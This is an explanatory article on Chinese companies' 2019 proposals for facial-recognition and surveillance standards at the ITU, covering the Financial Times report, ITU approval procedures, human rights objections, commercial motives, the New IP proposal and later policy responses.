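# Chinese companies' proposals for facial-recognition and surveillance standards at the International Telecommunication Union, 2019

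## What the Financial Times reported, and how the ITU makes standards

In 2019 several Chinese technology companies were writing international standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The work drew wide attention on 1 December 2019, when the Financial Times published *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, by Anna Gross, Madhumita Murgia and Yuan Yang. The reporters, who had obtained leaked documents, named ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom among the companies behind the proposals, which covered facial recognition, video monitoring, city surveillance and vehicle surveillance.

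The Financial Times's main claim was that the companies were trying to open up markets in the developing world, where governments often adopt ITU standards as policy. Human rights lawyers told the newspaper that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Delegates told the Financial Times that companies were increasingly writing ITU standards in place of governments, a remark that Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* repeated. The face-recognition draft was due to be completed by the end of 2019. A standard for smart street lights had already been approved in June, as Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) noted.

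ZTE makes telecommunications equipment. Its shares trade in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and its largest shareholder is a partly state-owned holding company. China Telecom is a state-owned network operator. Dahua is a private-sector firm that makes security cameras. Less than two months before the article appeared, the US government put Dahua on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods and technology. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), added 28 names. Twenty were Chinese government bodies, nearly all police bureaus in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The bureau said it listed them for their part in human rights violations against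 Muslim minorities.

### What a technical standard does

A technical standard sets out one agreed way of doing something, so that products from different makers work together. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) gave the example of the MP3 audio standard, which specifies how to encode a song so that any device can play it, but doesn't restrict which songs can be encoded. Compliance is usually voluntary, but a firm that ignores a common standard may struggle to compete, and governments sometimes make standards compulsory, particularly on safety. The UN human rights office made both points in a report that the Czech Republic submitted to the ITU's governing council as *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023).

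A company benefits when a standard matches how its products already work, because it can sell them at once while its rivals have to redesign theirs. It may also earn licence fees if the standard relies on a patent it owns, since anyone who follows the standard may need its permission. The ITU therefore asks participants to disclose relevant patents early, and the chair of every meeting has to ask whether anyone present knows of one.

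The MP3 comparison fits only some of the ITU's approved standards, which the agency calls Recommendations. Under Resolution 1, the standardization assembly's rules of procedure (ITU, 2016), a Recommendation may also give guidance on organisational and operational matters, or recommend procedures for particular applications. A list of what a surveillance system should be able to do can therefore qualify even if it doesn't specify a file format.

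### The ITU and other standards bodies

The ITU began in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union and became a UN agency in 1947. It has 193 member states and some 900 other members, including companies, universities and regional organisations (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, 2023). Companies join as "sector members", which have had a formal part in the ITU's decision-making since 1994 and whose rights the ITU constitution has recognised since 1998. Sector members can propose, draft and argue for texts, but only states can vote.

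ITU-T, one of the ITU's three sectors, writes technical standards for telecommunications. Committees called study groups draft the standards, each in its own field. Study Group 16, which covered multimedia, handled the face-recognition draft. Every four years, an assembly of the members sets up the study groups and decides what they work on.

Governments have a smaller role in other standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each admit one national body per country, which may be public or private, and those bodies nominate the experts who write the standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols, lets anyone take part and works by rough consensus. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which engineers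 or member companies vote on standards. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. Companies join it through one of seven regional and national standards organisations and try to reach consensus, but can vote if they fail.

The Financial Times described the IETF, IEEE and 3GPP as regional bodies of Europe and North America, dominated by domestic industry. This is too simple, since 3GPP's seven partners include organisations from China, Japan, South Korea and India, but European and North American businesses do take part heavily in all three bodies. At the ITU, by contrast, every state has an equal vote, whether or not it has a technology industry.

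### From a contribution to a draft

A Recommendation starts with a written contribution from a member to a study group. The ITU secretariat must receive the contribution at least 12 calendar days before the meeting that will discuss it, under the working methods in ITU (2018), a revision that took effect in September 2019. The face-recognition draft probably began with ITU's *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017), an October 2017 contribution that included an initial text. Its code, F.FRSReqs, is two letters shorter than the draft's later code, F.FRAVSReqs.

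The study group then decides whether to accept the proposal as a work item. Participants at the meeting fill in a template with the scope of the planned text, a summary, the editors, a target date, the intended approval route and the members that have promised to contribute. The working methods require no vote or comment period at this step, so a member that opposes the proposal has to object at the meeting. One member, commenting on a later revision of the rules, argued that the decision should rest on consensus in the meeting and not only on a list of supporters.

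A rapporteur, the expert in charge of a subject area, then works with one or more editors to draft a text from members' contributions, partly at meetings and partly by correspondence. Any member registered with the group can send further contributions on all or part of the draft. There is no fixed time limit, but the Financial Times reported that it usually takes about two years to get from first draft to adoption. The group may drop an item that has attracted no contributions over two successive meetings.

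### The two approval routes

A finished draft with policy or regulatory implications goes through the traditional approval process (TAP), and any other draft goes through the alternative approval process (AAP). An approved Recommendation has the same status under either process.

By default, Resolution 1 assigns texts on numbering, addressing, tariffs, charging and accounting to the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), and everything else, including facial recognition, to the faster Alternative Approval Process (AAP). A state or sector member can request a change in writing, with reasons, but needs a seconder. The states and sector members present decide by consensus; if they cannot agree, the states vote. The request must be made before the study group sends the draft for approval.

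Recommendation A.8 sets out the steps of AAP. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Proposed Modification to ITU-T Recommendation A.8* (2020) reproduces the text with two amendments the regional organisation wanted. The study group, or one of its working parties, first gives "consent", meaning it considers the draft mature. A four-week "last call" follows, in which any state or sector member may object, giving reasons and suggesting changes. Associates, a class of member with narrower rights, may comment only at this stage, according to ITU's *Alternative Approval Process (AAP)*. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation when the four weeks end. The ITU introduced AAP in the early 2000s to get standards to market sooner, and Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported the first two approvals under it.

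If a draft draws objections, the study group's chair, in consultation with the secretariat, either takes it to the next meeting or has experts revise it and opens an additional three-week review, again for states and sector members. If substantive comments still come in, the draft goes to a study group meeting, with at least three weeks' notice. The meeting tries to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If it can't, the text passes unless two or more of the states present oppose it. A company can therefore delay a draft under AAP, but it needs governments to block one. A state that is unsure may ask during the meeting for another four weeks to decide.

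At that meeting, a single state can also take the draft off the ordinary AAP track by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications. The draft then goes either to TAP or to a new last call. ITU's *About AAP* has a status code for drafts that move to TAP in this way. In November 2020 the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity proposed limiting such declarations to the changes under discussion. The current edition of A.8, ITU (2024), did not change the approval process.

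TAP is slower, and governments control it. After the study group has "determined" that a draft is mature, the ITU gives at least three months' notice of the meeting that will consider it, and circulates the text in the official languages at least one month before the meeting. Meanwhile it asks member states whether the study group may proceed to approval. Companies have no say in this consultation, which closes seven working days before the meeting. At least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour, although the meeting can still go ahead if no state replies. At the meeting, one opposing delegation is enough to block the text. Here too a delegation can ask for four more weeks, and its government can block the text by formally opposing it within that time.

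It takes two governments to stop a draft at the final AAP meeting, but only one under TAP. The face-recognition draft moved from AAP to TAP in 2020, and the study group abandoned it in April 2021.

### Who may attend, and what outsiders can read

Study group meetings are closed to the public. States, sector members and other registered members send delegates. A chair may also invite individual experts, who can present papers and join the discussion.

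Anyone can look up a work item in the ITU's online work programme. The entry for the face-recognition draft, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), gives the title, the two editors, the approval route and a line on what happened to the draft. The listing for the version current when the story broke, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019), records a Word file of about 690 kilobytes that the ITU posted on 14 October 2019, during a study group meeting in Geneva. Only people with a member's account can open the file, which excludes most of the people whose faces such systems scan. Members may pass documents to outside experts they want to consult, unless the group has declared a document confidential, so many organisations could have read the draft before the newspaper did.

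The public record confirms parts of the article. It lists the face-recognition item, first registered in November 2017, and a companion item on vehicles, ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). The vehicle item is on the AAP route, and its three editors include the two from the face-recognition item. The field for supporting members is blank in both entries, so neither shows which company was behind the work. Delimatsis and colleagues attribute the face-recognition draft to China Telecom and describe many of the same uses that the newspaper listed.

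Other details come only from press accounts. They include Dahua's role and the most quoted detail, a requirement that systems store features such as race and skin colour in a database. The South China Morning Post, Engadget and Biometric Update all repeat that Dahua was among the proposers, but none links it to a particular draft. The South China Morning Post asked the ITU, ZTE and Dahua for comment, but none replied immediately.

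## The view that the drafts endangered human rights

Most of the human rights criticism concerned the face-recognition draft, which China Telecom had proposed. The ITU lists the group's parent company, China Telecommunications Corporation, as the source of the first contribution, dated 26 September 2017, two months before the work item was registered. Teleanu's study of China's role in standards bodies, *The geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), dates the proposal to 2019, and Delimatsis and colleagues describe a push that began that autumn. By then members had had two years to comment on the draft.

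### What the draft required

Under the draft, a surveillance system had to detect faces in pictures and video, turn their features into structured records and store the records in a searchable database. The features included race, skin colour, face style, birthmarks and scars, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the South China Morning Post. A record with a field for skin colour lets an operator search for everyone with a given skin colour, whereas a stored photograph alone only lets the operator look for one face.

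Teleanu lists three kinds of matching that the system had to perform:

- One-to-one: comparing two images, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport photograph.
- One-to-many: comparing one image with a whole library, as when police look up a suspect.
- Many-to-many: comparing every image in one library with every image in another.

The system also had to accept pictures from phones, cameras and scanned photographs.

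The suggested uses went well beyond policing and included checking identities at airports, railway stations, hotels and construction sites, recording staff attendance, and recognising customers in shops. In one example, an operator could trace the movements of people who often appeared at certain spots in a shopping mall at certain times. These people are under no suspicion and, unlike a traveller at a passport gate, may not know that anyone is tracking them.

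Many-to-many matching risks producing many false matches, because errors grow with the number of comparisons. The draft proposed comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library" to find criminals in hiding. Suppose, with invented figures, that police compare 1,000 fugitives with a city of 1,000,000 residents, which takes one billion comparisons. If the system wrongly accepts one in every million pairs of different people, it produces about 1,000 false matches. If 20 of the fugitives live in the city and the system finds them all, only about 2 per cent of the roughly 1,020 matches are right. The same software would give about one false match when looking up a single suspect in the same city.

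An operator can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance. At one false match per billion comparisons, the same search would yield about one, though a stricter setting also misses more of the real fugitives. Officers can also check each match before they act on it. The harm therefore depends on the settings and on police practice, and the error rate alone isn't enough reason to reject the technique. Still, a system accurate enough for a passport gate may be poorly suited to searching a whole population.

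### Race as a search field

European critics argued that a system able to identify gender, age, race and skin colour could lead to discrimination and to false accusations against members of particular groups. Defenders can answer that police descriptions of suspects have always included such details, and that a scar or birthmark helps to tell two people apart. Caitlin Bishop, a Privacy International campaigner, told Asher-Schapiro for *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand had also sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity, but that the Chinese approach was unmatched in scale and centralisation.

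Her comparison concerned a set of Chinese police standards published in 2021 by IPVM, a surveillance-industry research group. The Ministry of Public Security and police departments in Henan, Xinjiang and Shenzhen wrote them with large surveillance firms. The standards classify faces by dozens of characteristics, from eyebrow size to ethnicity, and one sorts skin colour into white, black, brown, yellow and other. IPVM said Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision co-wrote GA/T1400.3-2017, a standard with an ethnicity identifier, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. Dahua denied helping to draft standards for detecting ethnic groups and said it had no part in the section that mentions ethnic groups.

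The standards refer to China's 56 official ethnic groups but don't name Uyghurs, as Techdirt noted in *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* (2021). However, Bresee, a facial-recognition company with the same parent as Uniview, had posted an explainer on its website describing the ethnicity code as a way to track Uyghurs and Tibetans. It is less clear how much of this was in use. Greg Walton, who studies police databases, told Asher-Schapiro that many of them already had fields for race and skin colour, but that these were not always filled in.

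These texts are separate from the ITU draft and don't establish what China Telecom intended. They are more relevant to another reply to the critics, that a voluntary standard can't hurt anyone. Some of the police standards describe ethnic sorting as optional, but IPVM said suppliers treat it as a requirement in practice. In November 2020, companies bidding to supply cameras to a small housing project in Beijing had to comply with one that lets operators sort people by hairstyle, ethnicity or skin tone. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory for a sale when the buyer writes it into the tender. An ITU standard could spread in the same way, particularly in countries that adopt ITU standards as policy.

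### Missing safeguards

The European Commission presented its objections at a virtual meeting of the study group in April 2020. According to Delimatsis and colleagues, the Commission objected that the draft offered a range of uses to public and private bodies without any safeguards for personal data or privacy. It concluded that nobody could implement the draft in the European Union without violating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also warned that if other countries built systems to this standard, it could become harder to transfer Europeans' personal data to them, since the GDPR restricts transfers to places that protect data poorly.

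The Commission asked only that the ITU treat the draft as a text with policy or regulatory implications and move it from the Alternative Approval Process (AAP) to the stricter Traditional Approval Process (TAP). The United States, Canada and Australia shared its concerns and questioned whether the ITU had a mandate to adopt norms in this field.

One can object that a standard that omits privacy protections does not forbid them. An operator could build every function in the draft and still obtain consent, limit access and delete old records, as local law requires. The absence of safeguards alone is therefore not enough to support the Commission's claim that the draft could not be implemented in Europe. The GDPR also leaves most police work to a separate EU directive, so the Commission's argument applied more to the shops and employers in the draft than to the police.

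This answer works best where a good privacy law exists. In a country without one, the standard might be the most detailed guidance a ministry had when it bought a system, and it would cover what to collect but not what to withhold. According to Teleanu, critics wanted at least a clear statement that nobody may sell biometric data or pass it on without the person's consent. She also mentions security requirements in the draft, but keeping intruders out of a database does not stop its owner from misusing it.

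### Who should decide

The human rights lawyers objected that the draft's use cases and data requirements set policy. A UN text that lists attendance checks among its applications comes closer to endorsing employers' scanning of their staff than one that only defines a file format.

Axios acknowledged the opposing argument, writing that "technical standards do not commit atrocities." Face recognition can unlock phones and identify missing people, and those uses also require compatible products. Engineers also have to know what a system is for before they can specify it, so a list of uses is not improper in itself. But the requirements Teleanu describes concern what a system should be able to do, and compatibility between brands explains only some of them. The critics won on the procedural question, since the study group moved the draft to TAP.

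Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, objected that the meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", Biometric Update reported. The UN human rights office found a similar lack of expertise across standards bodies in a 2023 report that the Czech Republic passed to the ITU's council. Participants mostly came from engineering, computer science and the natural sciences, and few standards bodies employed human rights staff for this work.

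Governments can fill that gap because they can send anyone they like and consult outside experts. They did raise rights objections in this case, but the objections on record date from the spring of 2020, more than two years after the proposal and a few months after the leak. Members may have complained earlier in private. Still, government scrutiny is an unreliable safeguard if it depends on a leak, and Delimatsis and colleagues doubt that the wider public or academics would have heard of the dispute without the newspaper.

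Ansari also thought the technology was too immature for standards. Other critics said that legal rules on face recognition were only starting to emerge, and that a technical standard might get ahead of them. Teleanu answers that companies were already writing and using their own specifications, so rejecting one draft would not stop deployment.

#### Whether the ITU should handle privacy at all

Some defenders of privacy themselves saw a problem with the demand for safeguards. Delimatsis and colleagues quote the argument that privacy is a human rights issue and that the ITU is the wrong place to discuss it, because the UN Human Rights Council, the Human Rights Committee and the UN's special rapporteurs know more about it and have a clearer mandate. Many ITU member states also restrict privacy at home. If the agency began to shape national privacy rules, those states would have a say in them,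 which might weaken protection.

Without safeguards, the draft would recommend intrusive systems with no limits on their use, but adding safeguards would have the ITU settle questions that critics wanted left to legislatures and human rights bodies. Anyone who accepts both objections has to oppose the draft however China Telecom amends it. Some critics held that safeguards for the lawful use of face recognition were beyond the scope of any technical standard. Others suggested leaving the subject to ISO and the IEC, which had their own biometric standards, though moving the work there would not by itself supply the missing privacy rules.

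Romania instead argued in a later contribution that the ITU, as part of the UN family, should uphold UN values, and that ethical limits and clear criteria had to come before any standard. It cited concerns about face recognition from other parts of the UN, including the human rights office. Delimatsis and colleagues offer a legal basis for this position. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the ITU refers to the UN's obligation to promote the aims in Article 55 of its Charter, which include universal respect for human rights.

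The agreement requires less than Romania asked for. Under its fourth article, the ITU must let the UN submit formal recommendations and must consult the UN about them. Deriving a duty to screen each draft from this article takes a further inference, and Delimatsis and colleagues state their own conclusion cautiously, as something "one may submit".

The UN human rights office reached a similar conclusion on firmer grounds, the duties of member states. Governments remain bound by their human rights obligations when they act at the ITU. They must not propose or support a standard that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy. If a standards body adopts a text that conflicts with human rights law, they must disregard it and should not compel companies to apply it. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, companies have a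 responsibility to assess the effects of the standards they help to write. They should consult the people affected and publish the results. By that reasoning, China Telecom should have examined how police or employers might misuse its draft before asking the ITU to adopt it.

The office overstated one point when it wrote that the ITU can adopt standards only with consensus among its member states. Under AAP, where the face-recognition draft began, no government has to support a text for it to pass, as long as nobody objects.

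### The end of the draft

The draft that the ITU posted in October 2019 was still under AAP. According to the ITU's record, the switch to TAP came in March 2020, so the study group had begun to change the approval process before the April meeting at which the Commission spoke. The ITU confirmed the switch in June.

China Telecom tried again at a meeting on 14–16 December 2020. Twenty EU member states, the European Commission, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan opposed the draft. A China Telecom employee chaired the meeting and, according to Delimatsis and colleagues, "seems to have had difficulties accepting the lack of consensus". Theirs is the only account of the chair's conduct, and they sympathise with the opponents. Even so, it is a poor arrangement for an employee of the proposing company to judge whether its proposal has enough support.

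The participants agreed to stop work in April 2021. The ITU's entry gives no reason, but Teleanu mentions several rounds of controversial discussions. Under TAP, one government's opposition was enough to block the draft, and 25 opposed it, so its supporters had no realistic way to get it through. The human rights objections clearly helped to organise that opposition, but it is harder to tell how far they caused it, because the same governments also had commercial and strategic reasons to resist.

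### Human rights at the ITU since then

The ITU had acknowledged "the overarching pre-eminence of human rights" in its strategic plan for 2020–2023, while the face-recognition draft was still under consideration, but the phrase did not create a procedure. By 2023, according to the UN human rights office, 54 member states had called for a human rights-based approach to technical standards at the ITU and elsewhere.

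In May 2025 EU governments raised the matter with the advisory group that oversees the ITU's standards work, in a contribution listed as *Human rights and technical standardization* (2025). The advisory group asked the secretariat to find out what study-group leaders knew about the subject and how other bodies dealt with it. The same year the ITU reported a joint work plan with the UN human rights office on standards and human rights.

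For its survey, the ITU (2025) approached about 120 people, mostly study-group chairs and vice-chairs but also some of its own staff, and received 55 replies. Of the 50 who answered the question, 84 per cent considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work, and 56 per cent said their group took them into account. Only a third knew of any process, guidance or internal discussion for doing so. One respondent wrote of human rights and technical standards, "I think that there is no relationship between them". The percentages may make the organisation look better than it is, since fewer than half of those approached replied, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

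Another respondent described a Chinese proposal that turned out better than the face-recognition draft. Human rights specialists in the security study group, some of them brought in by governments such as the United Kingdom's, were worried by the wording of what became Recommendation X.1451. They decided that the drafters meant no harm and asked them to rewrite it, and China agreed. The case supports Ansari's point about who attends, because people with the right training could tell a badly worded text from a dangerous one and suggest a fix. The outcome also depended on a few individuals, who declined to offer general training because they didn't think it would work on a larger scale.

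The secretariat proposed checklists, training, a label for standards that take account of human rights, an AI tool to screen drafts, and a dedicated staff member to coordinate the work. In November 2025, it presented these measures for members to consider at the advisory group's January 2026 meeting. None of the measures would give anyone the power to stop a draft, and only a tenth of those who answered a question about support asked for accountability mechanisms.

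In *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025), the ITU secretariat reported that other standards bodies had gone further or were considering doing so. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute was considering a short human rights check at three stages: when members approve a new work item, when the draft matures and before publication. A similar check at the ITU in 2017 would have applied to the face-recognition proposal from the start. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, admit EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses, and these organisations have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts. The secretariat also found that experts in some bodies regard talk of human rights as "too political", which discourages them from raising the subject early.

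EU governments continued to press for human rights at the ITU in 2026. *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (Council of the EU, 2026), their agreed position for the agency's four-yearly conference in Doha that November, opened by defending a governance model based on human rights. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that 179 member states settled the agency's priorities at the conference, with agreements on AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications.

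## The view that the proposals were a bid for markets and influence

The argument behind the Financial Times's main claim, that the companies were trying to open up markets in the developing world, has four steps:

1. A company persuades the ITU to approve a standard that matches a product it already sells.
2. Governments in poorer countries, which have few engineers to write standards of their own, adopt the ITU's.
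3. Chinese banks and companies offer those governments loans and equipment that meet the standard.
4. Once the equipment is running, switching to another maker costs too much.

Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards. Axios also reported that humanitarian groups feared that successful standards would fund more research into technology the Chinese state uses for repression, and that companies would then sell the results.

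The evidence for the four steps is uneven. It is strongest for loans and equipment, which China can supply without the ITU's help.

### The street-light standard

The smart street-light standard, Recommendation Y.4458, was the only text in the Financial Times's story that the ITU had already approved, so it offers the best test of whether a company wrote its own product into a standard. Four of the six members that supported it were Chinese, according to ITU's *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* (2019): the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the state-owned operator China Mobile, and the network-equipment makers ZTE and Fiberhome. The other two were the Russian research institute NIIR and Egypt. One of the standard's two editors worked for China Mobile and the other for ZTE.

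The ITU's approval record shows that Study Group 20, which covers smart cities, consented to the standard on 13 December 2018, and that the standard passed on 6 June 2019 under AAP, the faster approval route. Approval took nearly six months instead of the minimum four weeks, so members may well have commented on the standard, but no government had it moved to TAP, the stricter route.

According to press accounts of the leak, the standard allowed video monitoring as an option, and an anonymous source said that the standard mirrored a ZTE product called Smart Street 2.0.

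The dates fit that claim. ZTE unveiled Smart Street 2.0 at a trade fair in Hanover on 20 March 2017, and the ITU registered the street-light work item eight days later. Members normally submit proposals well before a meeting, so the backers had probably written theirs before the launch. ZTE seems to have been promoting a product and a standard in the same field at the same time. This is common among companies that write standards, and it doesn't prove that the backers based the text on Smart Street 2.0.

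Smart Street 2.0 and the Recommendation match only in part. ZTE (2017) described Smart Street 2.0 as a system for managing a whole street. It guided drivers to free parking spaces and took their payments, showed weather and advertisements on LED displays, and sent a lorry when a bin was 80 per cent full. Its street lights brightened and dimmed with the time of day, the weather and activity in the street, and a central "command & control centre" ran everything. The Recommendation covers only the lights. Its official summary, ITU (2019), describes requirements and a functional architecture for a street-light service that saves energy and makes maintenance more efficient, with use cases in an appendix. Both include centrally managed lights, but almost all smart street-light systems do.

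ZTE did not mention cameras or video in its announcement. The system ran on a low-power wide-area network, a type of radio link for sensors that send small amounts of data, and such links are too slow for video. The product ZTE launched therefore had no equivalent of the video option that made the street-light standard newsworthy. The company may have added cameras later. The ITU didn't mention video in its summary either, but the summary is only three sentences long and could easily have left out an optional function.

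The anonymous claim is plausible but unproven. Only a clause-by-clause comparison of the Recommendation's requirements with ZTE's product specifications could confirm it, and no one has published one. The ITU lists the Recommendation as in force.

A company can also gain from a standard that does not copy its product. Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations told a US congressional commission that China had submitted 42 per cent of all ITU-T contributions on the internet of things. His testimony, *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), also cited research that found Chinese editors had led the work on every ITU standard for measuring the performance of smart cities. The researchers argued that controlling these measures influences what people expect of a smart city, including how much data it shares. If a city is scored on functions that Chinese companies already offer,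 its officials have a reason to buy those functions, though rivals are free to offer them too.

### Whether governments adopt ITU standards

The Financial Times cited unnamed experts as saying that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Its named source was Richard Wingfield, head of legal at Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online. He said that African states "tend to go along with" what China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves.

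This covers both how governments behave in ITU meetings and what they do at home with an approved standard. There is some evidence on the meetings. In December 2020 Burundi, speaking for ten African countries, supported a Chinese proposal for a new internet protocol.

There is much less evidence that governments adopted the standards at home. The Financial Times's experts gave no example to support their claim. The South China Morning Post and Biometric Update repeated the claim in their reports on the article, and Delimatsis and colleagues cite the Financial Times and Biometric Update for it, so all of these sources rest on the Financial Times article. None of them names a government that adopted an ITU surveillance standard or a tender that required one. The tender for the housing project in Beijing specified a Chinese surveillance standard, not an ITU one.

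The lack of a documented case doesn't prove that adoption never happens. Regulators can copy an ITU text into national rules without attracting attention, and many governments don't publish their tenders. The study group abandoned the face-recognition draft, so nobody could have adopted it as an ITU standard. Still, the commercial argument and much of the human rights argument depend on adoption, and on surveillance both have only general statements to support them.

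### The spread of equipment

Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE, supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, according to a September 2019 working paper by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Thirty-six of those countries had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

Commentators, including Delimatsis and colleagues, often cite Feldstein's count of 63 countries alongside the claim about ITU standards, but it doesn't measure the effect of those standards. Feldstein published the count three months after the ITU approved the street-light standard, while the face-recognition draft was still unfinished. The companies had therefore reached those countries without an ITU standard for face recognition. Twenty-seven of the countries were outside the Belt and Road Initiative, so its loans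 can't explain all the sales either. The figure also counts countries rather than purchases, so a country with one small contract counts as much as one with a national camera network.

There is good evidence that China attaches standards to loans, but it comes from railways. According to Rühlig, China provides loans and construction firms but requires the recipient to accept Chinese technical standards. The high-speed line between Jakarta and Bandung in Indonesia, built with a loan from the China Development Bank, follows Chinese standards, as do lines in Nigeria and Laos and the railway from Ethiopia to Djibouti. In Turkmenistan, the authorisation of 83 Chinese standards reportedly saved the China National Petroleum Corporation 15 per cent of its investment in a gas field.

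These cases support Duesterberg's point about conditions, but they make the ITU less important to the argument. The standards were China's own, and Rühlig says that China spreads them through such projects without submitting them to international bodies. A company that designs and builds a system financed by a Chinese bank can use the specifications it knows. Rühlig thinks that smart-city technology spreads Chinese standards in the same way, though he notes that nobody keeps a register of such informal standards that could be used to measure this. He worries far more about this route than about China's work in the formal bodies.

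Chinese companies therefore need the ITU least where Chinese loans are available. An ITU standard would help them more in an open tender, where the buyer can choose among suppliers and may take a UN agency's approval as a sign of quality. Axios expected China to claim a UN "seal of approval". The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that ITU standards make new technologies legitimate in the eyes of governments that don't take part in other internet bodies.

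#### The cost of switching

The railway comparison is also imperfect because railways create more lock-in. Rühlig points out that a country building a line to Chinese specifications for signalling and voltage will depend on Chinese manufacturers for decades, because other makers' equipment will not work on it. Cameras are easier to replace, although a city may also have to replace the software and retrain its staff.

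A public standard can even make it cheaper to switch suppliers. Face-recognition programs turn each face into a string of numbers, and one company's program usually can't read another's numbers, so a customer who switches may have to process every stored photograph again. If an international standard fixed a common format, rival companies could read the old records and compete for the next contract. The original company could still earn income from patents, but Rühlig notes that owners of patents in a standard have to license them on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

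The face-recognition draft would probably have had little effect either way, since any competent maker could build the functions it required. Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had a broader concern, telling Axios that China's rush to entrench its standards shuts out others and so holds back innovation. That is a real drawback if the first standard is poor, but it applies to early standards from any country.

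### New IP

The proposal that Burundi supported was much more ambitious than a camera standard. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standardization advisory group to study a "New IP" to replace the protocols that carry data across the internet. Huawei argued that the existing protocols were unsuited to new digital applications.

Dutch and British internet registries objected when the advisory group met in February 2020. They said that internet protocols develop from the bottom up and that the IETF and its sister research body were already doing the relevant work. The United Kingdom, the EU and its member states later added that they saw no evidence the existing arrangements had failed. They argued that parallel work at the ITU could raise costs and make networks less compatible, and that a protocol controlled by established operators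 might split the internet into locally controlled networks.

The decisive meeting took place on 11 December 2020 in Study Group 13, which deals with future networks. About 100 Chinese participants attended. Every EU member state opposed the proposal, as did the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The study group's next plenary reached no consensus and ended the discussion. Many of the same governments opposed China Telecom's face-recognition draft the following week.

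New IP is the strongest evidence that the Chinese government and Chinese companies were seeking influence together. A ministry co-signed the proposal, which concerned the design of the internet itself. China also found African allies, as Wingfield would have predicted, although the ten governments may have had their own reasons. The outcome shows how little a large delegation can achieve when a study group works by consensus. Chinese organisations' share of all contributions to ITU-T study groups rose from 28.8 per cent in 2012 to 54.4 per cent in 2021, according to Rühlig, but this share measures activity more than control.

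Backers sometimes keep pursuing a proposal after one organisation rejects it. Rühlig says the IETF had rejected the protocol before its backers took it to the ITU, and that it later reappeared in limited form at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Delimatsis and colleagues expected China to try again at the ITU with modified texts.

The opponents were also defending their own position, because European and American companies are strong in the IETF and would have lost influence if the work had moved to the ITU. Delimatsis and colleagues, who generally sympathise with the opponents, name "the preservation of Western normative dominance" as one of the things at stake.

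### American, European and Chinese policy

Western governments responded partly by paying more attention to the ITU. Delimatsis and colleagues report that the EU and its member states decided to strengthen their representation there, which had relied heavily on British delegates before Brexit. The EU also amended its law on standardisation because of concerns about Chinese influence in ETSI. Rühlig reports that American companies strongly criticised the change.

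The United States put forward an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to lead the agency, and in September 2022 member states elected her to succeed Zhao Houlin of China, who had been secretary-general since 2015. The secretary-general runs the secretariat but does not decide which standards pass. New IP and the face-recognition draft both failed while Zhao was in office.

The 2019 proposals became an issue in American policy again in July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. In a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, the administration listed the ITU among the organisations that had proposed frameworks for AI. It complained that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The last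 phrase closely resembles the Financial Times's account from almost six years earlier. The administration named no company or draft, and it did not mention that the ITU had abandoned the face-recognition draft in 2021. It proposed using American influence in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan a few days later, at a conference in Shanghai. The plan called for work on AI standards through the ITU, ISO and the IEC, and for help to developing countries. Support for these bodies can be read as a bid for influence, since China has built a strong presence in all three. But a government that wants international standards would likely support them too, because they are the main worldwide standards organisations with national representation.

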